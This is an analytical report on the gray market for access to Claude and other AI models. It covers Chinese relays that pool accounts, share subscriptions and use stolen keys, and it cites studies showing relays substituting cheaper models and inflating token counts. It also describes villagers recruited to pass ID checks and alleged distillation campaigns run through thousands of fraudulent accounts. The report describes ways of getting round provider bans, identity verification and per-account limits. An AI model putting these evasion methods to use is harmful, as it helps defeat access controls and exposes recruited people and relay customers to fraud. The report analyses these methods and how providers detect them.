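The trade is fairly open. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing told the technology news site The Information that six of the building's about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other American models (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), a news agency summary of Korean coverage of that investigation, puts the number of resellers nationwide in the tens of thousands but gives no basis for the figure.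 It also reports that some resellers register accounts with email addresses left over from cryptocurrency ventures, while others set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service. The field experiments on company formation suggest that such a shell would not be hard to get.

Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so banning one operator has little effect on the rest of it. If Anthropic closes the accounts in a relay's pool, the operator can buy more from the same merchants. If the operator gives up, the merchants sell to its competitors and the customers move to another relay. Qian writes that suppliers can help set up a replacement within hours. Relays are illegal in China without registration and a security assessment, and small ones are more likely than big ones to escape punishment, which encourages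 the market to stay fragmented.

Anthropic sees the text of the requests, but the account details and network address belong to the relay. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told WIRED that the company has worked to disrupt the networks that forward requests from China.

### How relays undercut Anthropic's prices

Providers bill API customers by the token, a short piece of text. Qian found that relays usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that would cost $1 from Anthropic. That is about 14 cents at 7 yuan to the dollar, the rate used for all conversions here. Relay prices are generally 70–90% below official prices, according to Qian.

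Some relays advertise much bigger discounts. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, ranked 49 relays and found median discounts of 94% to 98% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or about $61. Lenhard converts this to 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, but the price works out to 0.13 yuan, or less than 2 cents, per dollar of usage.

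Much of the discount may come from Anthropic's own pricing. Anthropic sells Claude both by the token through its API and by monthly subscription with usage limits. A heavy user of the $200 plan can get far more than $200 worth of tokens at API prices. Qian describes relays that divide one such plan among several customers and give each an hourly allowance. She doesn't say how many relays do this or how much usage a plan yields. Anthropic explicitly bans sharing subscriptions this way, which suggests that it regards the practice as a real problem.

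There is direct evidence that people resell discounts and promotions, although much of it concerns models from companies other than Anthropic. Huxiu's *闲鱼正成AI时代最大黑市* (2026) describes a Chinese second-hand marketplace where sellers list new offers within hours of their launch. Sellers offered student discounts on Google's Gemini and extra usage that OpenAI had given people for inviting friends. One allowance worth more than $100 cost 3 yuan. Buyers risked losing the account, sometimes because the seller took it back.

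Resellers also collect free credit by opening many accounts. Qian says Anthropic has offered new API users $5 in credit. Lenhard saw mass sign-ups for free credit while working as an engineer at an AI gateway. Qian also says that relays buy unused allowances from other people's accounts, but gives no figures.

The evidence on stolen payment cards is weaker. Qian says accounts bought with them can enter the pool, but that their share is hard to verify. These accounts cost the relay almost nothing because someone else bears the loss.

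A relay can also save money by cheating its customers. It may answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer chose, a practice researchers have measured. It may also bill for more tokens than necessary, though some of the extra tokens are a side effect of switching accounts. Providers charge much less for text that an account has sent recently, and a customer loses this discount when the relay moves the conversation to another account. Qian says outsiders can't easily tell this side effect from deliberate padding.

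The claim that relays sell their customers' conversations has the least support. A relay's server handles every request and answer in full, including the code that programmers are working on. AI developers could use these records to train other models, and criminals could use them for fraud or blackmail. Several Chinese developers have said that selling the logs is the relays' real business and that they offer cheap access only to attract customers. Qian calls systematic log sales unverified. Collections of Claude's answers with no clear origin circulate publicly, but they may not have come from relays.

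### When an account pays for itself

A relay's cost per dollar of usage is the price of an account divided by the API price of all the usage customers get from that account before Anthropic closes it.

Suppose a relay pays $200 for a monthly plan and gets $100 of usage a day from it. The $100 is an assumption, since the true figure depends on Anthropic's limits and on how busy the relay keeps the account. If the account lasts 30 days, the relay gets $3,000 of usage at 6.7 cents per dollar. If it sells that usage at 14 cents per dollar, it takes in $420 and has $220 left for servers, phone numbers and profit. It recovers the price of the account after just over 14 days.

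The table shows the relay's cost per dollar of usage if Anthropic closes accounts sooner or sets tighter limits.

| Account lasts | $100 of usage a day | $50 a day | $25 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6.7 cents | 13.3 cents | 26.7 cents |
| 15 days | 13.3 cents | 26.7 cents | 53.3 cents |
| 7 days | 28.6 cents | 57.1 cents | $1.14 |
| 2 days | $1.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |

At a selling price of 14 cents, the relay covers its costs in only three of the twelve cases. If accounts last two days on average, the relay pays as much as an ordinary API customer even under the most generous limit.

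Halving the usage limit has the same effect on the relay as halving the life of the account. But a lower limit restricts every heavy subscriber, while faster closure harms only the honest customers whom Anthropic flags by mistake. A provider that closes accounts faster by acting on weaker evidence will make more of these mistakes.

These calculations change if the account costs less. A $5 free credit sells for about 70 cents at the same rate, so opening accounts to collect it is profitable only if the email address, phone number and labour cost less than that. An ID check that added a few dollars per account would make it unprofitable. A relay that pays with a stolen card, however, may profit from an account that lasts only an afternoon.

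Qian argues that a relay needs money from logs to sell at 5–10% of the official price. In the example, a shared plan that lasts the month brings the cost down to 6.7%, so a relay charging 10% would not need to sell logs. At 5%, it would lose 1.7 cents per dollar of usage and would have to make up the difference. It could do that by selling logs, but it could equally substitute a cheaper model or mix in accounts that cost it nothing.

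### Identities for sale

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for ID and selfies, which made at least some accounts harder to replace. Osawa reports in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code soon after the announcement. The timing doesn't prove that the new policy was the cause. Qian wrote in May that she could still use Claude from mainland China through a VPN without triggering the check.

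By November, sellers were advertising accounts tied to real people's identities. The Hong Kong news site HK01 found accounts in the names of Indonesian residents priced at 350 to 2,400 yuan, depending on the plan (Antipov, 2026, *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*). The sellers did not guarantee that Anthropic would leave the accounts open.

The highest price is about $343. If that includes a month of the $200 plan, the buyer is paying roughly $143 extra for the identity and the seller's effort. In the earlier example, a relay that bought such an account would need almost 25 days to recover its money, compared with 14. A relay buying in bulk might pay less, but it would still lose money on an account that Anthropic closed in the first week.

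One explanation of where the names come from is a widely shared story that nobody has independently confirmed. According to the Indonesian news site Tirto, whose account Antipov summarises, someone claimed on the Chinese social network RedNote to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra and offered villagers cash to complete identity checks for Claude accounts. The Indonesian blog Bhyllabus l'énigme, in *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026), traced versions of the story to social media posts and found no confirmation from Anthropic or the police. One of the posts linked it to an older tale, also unconfirmed, in which people signed villagers up for a share-trading app, sold the free shares given for joining and paid the villagers in rice.

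The method is plausible. Qian reports that agents have travelled to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to find people willing to pass checks in person, though this claim also rests on informal conversations and desk research. She points to Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to prove they are human. Scans taken in Cambodia and Kenya sold on a black market for less than $30.

A recruited person has a genuine document and a matching face, so they don't need to fake anything. Persona, the company that runs Anthropic's ID checks, analysed more than 27 million selfies that its systems had rejected as fraudulent across many industries in the first half of 2026. Antipov reports that 76.5% of these attempts did not involve AI-generated images. But the figure covers only the attempts that Persona caught, and a villager who held up her own identity card and took her own selfie would probably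 have passed.

The cash may be small compared with what she risks. The buyer of her account could use it for fraud under her name. If Anthropic closed the account, she might be unable to open another, because Anthropic's rules bar people who have lost an account from starting a new one. Anyone who kept copies of her card and images of her face could also try to open bank accounts or apply for loans as her. Qian regards these as harms of the black market that go well beyond the question of who may use Claude.

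A police notice republished in Shenzhen News's *警惕！个人实名账号出租出售竟暗藏洗钱犯罪陷阱* (2026) describes a similar scheme involving payment accounts. A gang in Xinjiang offered casual labourers 150 to 180 yuan a day. The labourers registered social media and shopping accounts in their own names, handed over bank card details and passed face checks for payment accounts. The gang then used the accounts to launder money from fraud and gambling. Police seized more than 500 phones and 280 payment accounts and took action against 17 suspects, six of them organisers.

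The labourers could be liable too. Chinese law forbids selling or lending internet accounts, or helping others pass identity checks. Even people who earned little or nothing from it can be fined up to 200,000 yuan, more than a thousand times the daily wage the gang offered. Knowingly helping online criminals can bring up to three years in prison. Different laws would apply to an Indonesian villager, who would have just as little control over what the buyer did with the account.

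### Storm-2139 and stolen keys

In the Microsoft case, the registered customers were real, had passed the checks to get access for their own use, and had not agreed to let anyone else use it. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. A customer has to supply an accurate name, location and contact details, and Microsoft decides who is eligible. The customer then receives API keys, which are strings of 52 random letters and numbers, and its software sends one with each request. Microsoft's system treats any request with a valid key as coming from that customer, whoever sent it.

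In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibit. According to Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), thieves had stolen the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft does not know exactly how the thieves got all of the keys, but its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says they collected exposed credentials from public sources. Developers sometimes leave keys in published code.

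Microsoft divides Storm-2139 into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted them and sold access at various prices, and users. These groups resemble Qian's three layers, but the access was stolen, and many of the buyers wanted content that Microsoft would have refused to any customer. Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities without their consent.

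Three of the users, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft first noticed the thefts because of prohibited images, so it might have detected a group that used the keys only for ordinary work much later. Azure generally charges by use, so the first sign of such a group might have been an unexpectedly large bill for the company that owned the key.

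Checks on the registered customers would not have helped, because those companies were who they claimed to be. A location check could also have failed, since the group routed traffic through a server with an address in Virginia, which would have looked normal for an American company. One of the accused appears to live in Iran, so a stolen key can get around sanctions controls as well as a company's own rules. Customers have to provide part of any better protection. Microsoft advises them to replace keys regularly, keep them out of published code and switch to a login method that controls access by user.

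Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft named four defendants in February 2025, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers blaming one another, and one claimed in an email that a single server in the network had more than 3,500 users. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online. Microsoft's published accounts include no reply to the allegations from the four defendants. Microsoft's later summary, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, says the seizure cut off the group's revenue but mentions no judgment against anyone.

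### Do bans stop the resale?

Qian concludes that "bans do not meaningfully stop the underlying behaviour". She considers this a safety problem as well as a commercial one. When a provider suspends an account for dangerous requests, it assumes it has denied access to a person. But a person using a relay can continue through another account, or split a harmful question across several accounts so that each part looks harmless.

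When a relay forwards a request to Claude, Anthropic still runs the model, sees the text and can refuse to answer. She therefore overstates the relay's control when she says that it, instead of the provider, controls how the model runs for these users. Anthropic does lose the ability to tell which requests came from the same person.

Low prices lend some support to her main claim, because they suggest that relays can replace accounts cheaply or that enough accounts survive to cover the cost of those that don't. Lenhard found very large discounts in June, two months after the ID checks began, so the checks had not yet made access scarce. However, the checks covered only selected users, and the Indonesian accounts appeared on sale later.

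But bans may still cost buyers money, even when resold access is cheap. Resale prices are usually compared with Anthropic's API price, which many permitted users don't pay. In the break-even example, an American who used the whole $200 plan would pay 6.7 cents per dollar of usage, less than half of what the relay charges its Chinese customers. The subscription compares less well for a light user, who would waste most of it.

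Prices also don't show how many people have stopped trying to get access. Some may have switched to Chinese models after losing several accounts, which would reduce demand and could lower prices. The remaining customers may be getting a worse product, with interruptions, substituted models and a stranger reading their code. If relays responded to account closures by lowering quality instead of raising prices, their listed prices would not change.

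Microsoft's experience with another group suggests that action against suppliers can have a large effect. Storm-1152, based in Vietnam, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold accounts to other criminals. Microsoft says that seizing the group's infrastructure in 2023 reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. It gives no time period for this figure, and the remaining 40% could still have been a very large number. Even so, the figure fits Qian's description of the market better than her conclusion about bans, since a supplier that serves many resellers is a more useful target than any single reseller.

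The newsletter DeepLearning.AI shares Qian's doubts in *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, and adds that restrictions can harm legitimate developers without stopping determined people. It advises Chinese businesses that want to offer American models to reach a legitimate agreement with Anthropic, but Anthropic's regional and ownership rules currently prevent most of them from doing so.

A better test of Qian's claim would compare the price and volume of relayed Claude requests before and after a large wave of account closures. If bans worked, the price should rise, the volume should fall, or both. The researchers would also have to confirm that the relays were still delivering Claude.

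## Tests of what relays deliver

Customers of a relay choose a model by name, but the relay controls which model answers. Researchers have tested relays by buying access and comparing the answers with those from official accounts. In three studies, between a quarter and almost half of the offers they tested did not behave like the advertised model. The tests also revealed unexplained charges and a way for customers of the same relay to learn about one another.

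### Relays in published research

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found relays by looking for their addresses in research code. They started with papers accepted by two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects whose public code called a model API, 21 sent requests to a relay. They then searched code on GitHub for the same addresses, which led them to more papers and relays, and repeated the search until they found no new ones. In total, they found 17 relays and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of these papers' authors worked in places such as China, where some models are restricted.

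Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 relays, so buyers often knew little about the seller. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three popular relays in depth. They tried eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each relay, for a total of 24 model-relay pairs, or endpoints. They did not test Claude.

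The largest drop was in medicine. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of 1,273 questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam when accessed through Google's API, but about 37% when accessed through the relays. Its score on a legal test fell by 40 to 43 percentage points. GPT-5-mini stayed close to its official results on both tests.

In a separate identity test, however, the model at all three relays matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays may have used the real model but reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money, which would have given customers a much worse service.

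Poor substitutes can also distort safety research. In one test of harmful requests, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the relays' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who relied on a relay would have underestimated how easily people could misuse the official model.

### How model fingerprinting works

A tester can often recognise a model from its answers, which is called fingerprinting. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions that one model answers the same way every time and others answer differently. For example, GPT-5.4 consistently gives 126°C as the boiling point of the chemical hexamethyldisilazane. A wrong answer is just as useful if the model keeps repeating it. The questions cover moderately obscure facts, because most models agree on well-known facts and no model is consistent about extremely obscure ones.

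The test has three steps:

1. Through the official API, the tester asks the genuine model for obscure facts and keeps the questions it answers consistently.
2. The tester asks those questions again to measure how often the genuine model contradicts itself. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 4.3% of its 681 questions.
3. The tester puts the questions to the relay and counts the answers that differ from the genuine model's. The relay fails if there are too many to blame on the model's own inconsistency. For Opus 4.6, the limit works out at roughly 8%.

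One platform selling Opus 4.6 had a mismatch rate of 4.3% and passed, while another had 47.9% and failed. In trials where the researchers knew which model was answering, the method detected all 155 swaps to a model in the same price class or a cheaper one, and it raised no false alarms on 16 genuine models.

Zhang and colleagues used a different tool, LLMmap, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of 60 known models and identifies the closest match. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. At two relays, the model advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download.

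A match like this suggests substitution but doesn't prove it. LLMmap can only identify models in its database, so it may match a model outside its database to the most similar one in it. Hidden instructions or changed settings can also alter a genuine model's answers. The supposed GPT-5 scored only 2 to 8 points below the official version on a mathematics contest, a much smaller gap than one would expect if it were GLM-4-9B.

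Four of the 11 mismatches also pointed to a newer or more expensive model from the same company. One relay charged $0.07 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash but appeared to deliver Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which Google charged $0.30. A relay paying Google's prices would lose money on that swap, so either this relay had a cheaper supply or LLMmap was wrong.

Fang and colleagues found that LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine endpoints, although they were comparing it with their own method. Zhang and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 3%, but their trial included only three genuine endpoints.

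Correctly detecting a swapped model does not prove fraud. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration and cost control as possible causes alongside misrepresentation. A pass does not prove that a relay always uses the genuine model, because the relay could detect the test questions and send only those to it.

### Twenty relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

In October 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and ten charged about the same or more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the genuine version usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times and compared each relay's accuracy with the official API's.

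Seven of the ten cheap relays differed from the official API on at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a link with price is suggestive but not firm. Some relays did much worse than the official API, including a cheap one that got 41% of its Opus 5 answers right, while the official API got all of them right.

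Wu and colleagues retested 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later. Five that had failed now passed, and two that had passed now failed. One of the new failures was a relay that charged the official price for Astra. It had matched the official API in the first round but scored 25 points lower in the second. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the prize had not been awarded yet. The relay may have been sending some requests to an older model.

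Partial substitution can be hard to detect. In simulations, the researchers replaced a quarter of the Opus 5 answers with answers from the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, and their test caught it every time. When they replaced a quarter of the Astra answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, the test caught it only 4% of the time.

They also checked whether relays respected limits on tools. A model can send the customer's software a request to run a tool, such as a web search, and the customer can forbid such requests. Four relays returned a total of 30 tool requests despite an explicit ban, 24 of them from one relay. There were none in the second round, and none from the official APIs. The researchers could not tell whether the relays had altered the answers or the models had failed to follow the ban. They found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers about code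 and software installation, but such additions might appear only in longer sessions or when a model can use real tools.

### Why the failure rates differ

| Study | What the researchers tested | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 models at 3 relays | Answers closest to another model's | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | Up to 6 models on 6 platforms | More mismatches than the genuine model's inconsistency explains | 7 of 28 (25%) |
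| Wu and colleagues, first round | 1 or 2 models at 20 relays | Accuracy different from the official API's | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Wu and colleagues, second round | 1 or 2 models at 19 relays | Accuracy different from the official API's | 11 of 35 (31%) |

The choice of test explains some of the difference. If the four matches to newer or more expensive models were false alarms, the rate in the first row would fall to 29%, close to the rate in the second row. Wu and colleagues also counted some small differences in accuracy, and several of those disappeared in the retest.

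Results also depend on which models are tested. When Fang and colleagues extended their survey to 11 platforms, 12 of 42 endpoints failed, and ten of those 12 were sold as Claude. Opus 4.6 failed on seven of the ten platforms that sold it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on three of 11, while GPT-5.4, which cost nearly as much, passed everywhere. Anthropic's stricter controls may make it harder for relays to keep a steady supply of real Claude, but none of the studies tested this.

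Price may also matter. Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version on one. But Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy across their 24 endpoints, so paying more does not guarantee the real model.

### Extra tokens and the real price of access

Wu and colleagues also sent identical requests to the relays and the official APIs and compared the number of input tokens each reported. Five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more tokens than the official API. For one short question to Astra, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while a cheap relay labeled R11 counted 4,418.

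R11 may have added long hidden instructions to the question or inflated the token count. Either way, it charged for the extra tokens, since the drop in the researchers' account balance matched R11's reported usage to the cent. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026), which describes another test for inflated token counts, treats a positive result as grounds for investigation, not as proof of misconduct.

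R11 charged 15% of the official price per token for Astra. For the short question and an answer of 133 tokens, about the average in R11's test, the official API would charge about 0.70 cents at the prices Fang and colleagues recorded in September. R11 would charge 0.19 cents, which is 27% of the official charge rather than 15% because of the extra input tokens.

The real price rises further if R11 sends some requests to a cheaper model. The price of a genuine answer is the price per answer divided by the share of answers that come from Astra, so a customer who gets Astra only half the time pays twice as much, on average, for each genuine answer.

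| Share of requests sent to another model | Price of a genuine answer, without extra tokens | With R11's extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% of official price | 27% |
| 25% | 20% | 37% |
| 50% | 30% | 55% |
| 75% | 60% | 110% |

Nobody outside R11 knows what share of its Astra answers came from another model. In the first round, R11 got 74.4% of its Astra answers right, compared with 99.2% for the official API. If substitution alone caused the gap, another model supplied at least 25% of the answers. That minimum assumes the substitute got every answer wrong, and the share would be higher if it got some right. But hidden instructions could also have lowered the score.

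The cost is lower for some customers than in the example. The extra tokens add little to the price of a long request, and a cheaper model's answer has some value if the task is easy. But customers who need the genuine model can't tell which answers to discard.

### What customers of one relay can learn about each other

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, found that a relay's customers can learn something about one another when they share one provider key.

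The leak comes from the discount that providers give for recently sent text. When a request begins with the same long passage as an earlier one, the provider reuses its stored work on that passage and reports how many tokens it reused. Providers keep this stored work separate for each customer, but they treat everyone using a shared key as one customer. Someone with a copy of a long document can therefore find out whether another customer of the relay recently sent it. For example, a rival with a leaked copy of a company's confidential instructions could confirm that someone was using them, but not who.

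Sun and colleagues tested five open-source relay or gateway programs. All five leaked in this way with both OpenAI and Anthropic when customers shared a key. So did three of four services that other people ran on such software. The problem extends beyond unauthorised sellers. On OpenRouter, a large service that discloses where it sends requests, the researchers found the leak for 12 of 28 models, which carried about a third of the traffic they considered.

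Recovering text that the snooper does not already have is much harder. The researchers did it once, for a sequence of eight words each chosen from a list of four, and found no reliable way to recover arbitrary text. They targeted only their own accounts, so they do not know whether anyone has used the leak against real customers.

A relay would have trouble closing the leak completely. Anthropic separates stored work by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account, and allows each organisation 100 workspaces. A relay with one organisation account and more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace.

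### Who gets the genuine model

Some prohibited users do not get the model they paid for because relays substitute another one. Anthropic's restrictions may therefore keep Claude from more people than the relays' sales suggest, including some who think they are using it.

But many endpoints pass. Sonnet 4.6 passed on eight of the 11 platforms that Fang and colleagues surveyed. Opus 5 passed both rounds at ten of the 20 relays that Wu and colleagues tested, and eight of those ten charged about the official price or more. As with shell companies, a determined buyer needs only one seller that delivers the advertised model, and websites that test relays for substitution may help buyers find one.

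The October results are weaker evidence about what buyers in China receive. Wu and colleagues sent every request from the United States and chose services with English websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal. They did not check whether providers had authorised the services. The relays that Zhang and colleagues found are closer to the Chinese market, since 16 of the 17 accepted Alipay or WeChat payments. However, they tested only three of these relays and did not test Claude.

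None of these tests can measure how much traffic relays carry, because buying a few hundred answers doesn't show how many other people are buying or where they live. In the research code, 23% of the projects that called a model API used a relay, but that figure covers only papers with public code from two conferences in 2024. A company that used a relay for its own software would have little reason to disclose it.

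Testers also can't tell from a relay's answers whether it uses shared subscriptions, stolen keys or ordinary paid accounts, or what happens to the conversations afterwards. A relay can return perfect answers and still keep a copy of every conversation.

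## Distillation campaigns run through fraudulent accounts

Distillation can help a developer build a competitor to a strong AI model. The developer sends the model questions and trains another model to imitate its answers. AI companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Since February 2026, Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, through thousands of accounts opened with false identities or stolen payment cards.

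The most valuable answers include the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem. Claude normally shows users only a summary of this text, so several of the alleged campaigns tried to get the full version.

### Many accounts, few requests from each

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, to three Chinese AI companies using about 24,000 accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for over 150,000, less than 1% of the total. The companies reached Claude through relays. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

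Anthropic then accused a much larger company, Alibaba, in a letter dated 10 June to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gave newer figures for Alibaba and added Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, bringing the number of accused companies to seven.

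| Campaign | Length | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February post) | Not given | 24,000 | 16 million | 667 | Unknown |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 45 days | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 1,152 | 26 |
| Alibaba's busiest day (September report) | 1 day | 3,500 | 3 million | 857 | 857 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period (September report) | 10 days | 5,380 | 300,000 | 56 | 6 |
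| Xiaomi (September report) | 20 days | 1,500 | 400,000 | 267 | 13 |

The figures in the June letter average 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A per-account limit low enough to stop that would make Claude useless to many paying customers. A programming tool such as Claude Code sends a new request after each step of a task, so one programmer can send more than 26 in a morning.

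Active accounts probably sent more than this average each day, because few are likely to have stayed open for all 45 days. If each lasted nine days, about 5,000 would have been open at a time, each sending 128 requests a day, which is still plausible for a busy programmer. The averages may also hide a few accounts that sent thousands of requests and would have been easier to catch.

On Alibaba's busiest day, with a cap of 100 exchanges per account, the operators would have needed 30,000 accounts instead of about 3,500 to keep up the same pace. Per-account limits therefore make a campaign more expensive but don't limit its size, and the added expense depends on the price of new accounts.

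The September report attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July. This period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two totals can't be added. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter took place in May and early June, the September total includes another 122 million. Either Alibaba's traffic rose to more than 2 million exchanges a day after 5 June, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic it had missed.

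### How Anthropic linked the accounts

Anthropic had to establish that thousands of accounts were working together and then identify who was using them. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods. The text of the requests also helped, because Anthropic saw hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on requests for careful data analysis, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A single request of this kind looks harmless.

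To identify the companies, Anthropic compared network addresses and examined metadata, the technical information that software sends with a request. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their platforms.

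The staff metadata is the strongest of this evidence because it points to particular people behind the relay. MiniMax's quick switch is weaker evidence, since many honest customers also try a new model on its first day. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its conclusions, but its post describes the signals without including the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has used the findings to argue for export controls on chips.

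Banks face a similar problem when they monitor transactions. Someone who splits a large cash deposit into small ones to stay under a reporting threshold looks like an ordinary customer at each branch, so the bank has to notice that the deposits belong together. Anthropic detected these campaigns from behaviour, after the accounts had passed its initial checks. A bank can sometimes freeze money still in the account, but Anthropic can't take back answers somebody has already copied. It did catch MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training.

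Unlike a bank, Anthropic often asks for ID only once an account looks suspicious, and it closes the account if the user fails the check. It has also tightened its checks on new educational, security research and start-up accounts, the types it said fraudsters exploited most often.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended more behavioural monitoring in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They advised providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than their price would suggest. A legitimate customer could match both descriptions, such as a freelance programmer who subscribes to Claude to meet a deadline.

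The agencies also suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. If a provider wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer gets worse answers without knowing it, as do customers of a relay that substitutes a cheaper model.

### Accusations from Washington, and the replies

OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. OpenAI has raised the issue since early 2025 and attributed such activity to DeepSeek, according to *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026). Google published a report on distillation in early 2026. All three American companies accused Chinese firms of coordinated campaigns in February 2026, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

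In a memo the White House released on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, warned that Chinese entities were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to distil American models. The government promised to share intelligence with AI companies, help them develop good practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren was unimpressed that the government had committed to exploring measures rather than taking any. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports Anthropic's complaint that Alibaba ran its campaign after the memo and in defiance of it. According to the dates in Anthropic's letter, the campaign began one day before the memo, though nearly all of it came afterwards.

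The three agencies went further than the White House. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI), and wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They added that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

The advisory's chronology is inconsistent. It says DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources, and those came out in August and September 2025. R1 also came out in early 2025, before the stated collection period ended. Either the dates or the list must be wrong, which matters because outsiders can't check the advisory against the underlying intelligence.

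Alibaba had no comment on the June letter, according to The Next Web, and did not immediately respond to Reuters about the September report (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). Neither Freifeld nor The Next Web includes a reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax to the February accusations. China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

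### How much the copied answers matter

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that "much" of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The number of exchanges can't establish this because it doesn't measure how much the Chinese models improved. Measuring that would require comparing models trained with and without the copied answers. Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own experiments, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it does not say how large they were.

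Some of the exchanges also served other purposes. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and most of them were used to clean up text that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba allegedly also used Claude to help build its systems for developing models.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. The companies saved at least some of these exchanges for training. The customers had apparently not agreed to this, and some of their requests contained internal company documents or working passwords. The customers were not trying to get around Anthropic's restrictions and had no way of knowing that an American company was receiving their data.

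Investors may care less about copying than governments do. In *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), analyst Harrison Rolfes compares Claude to a new car and its imitators to used ones, and expects many American businesses to keep paying for Claude.

### Labs as customers of ordinary relays

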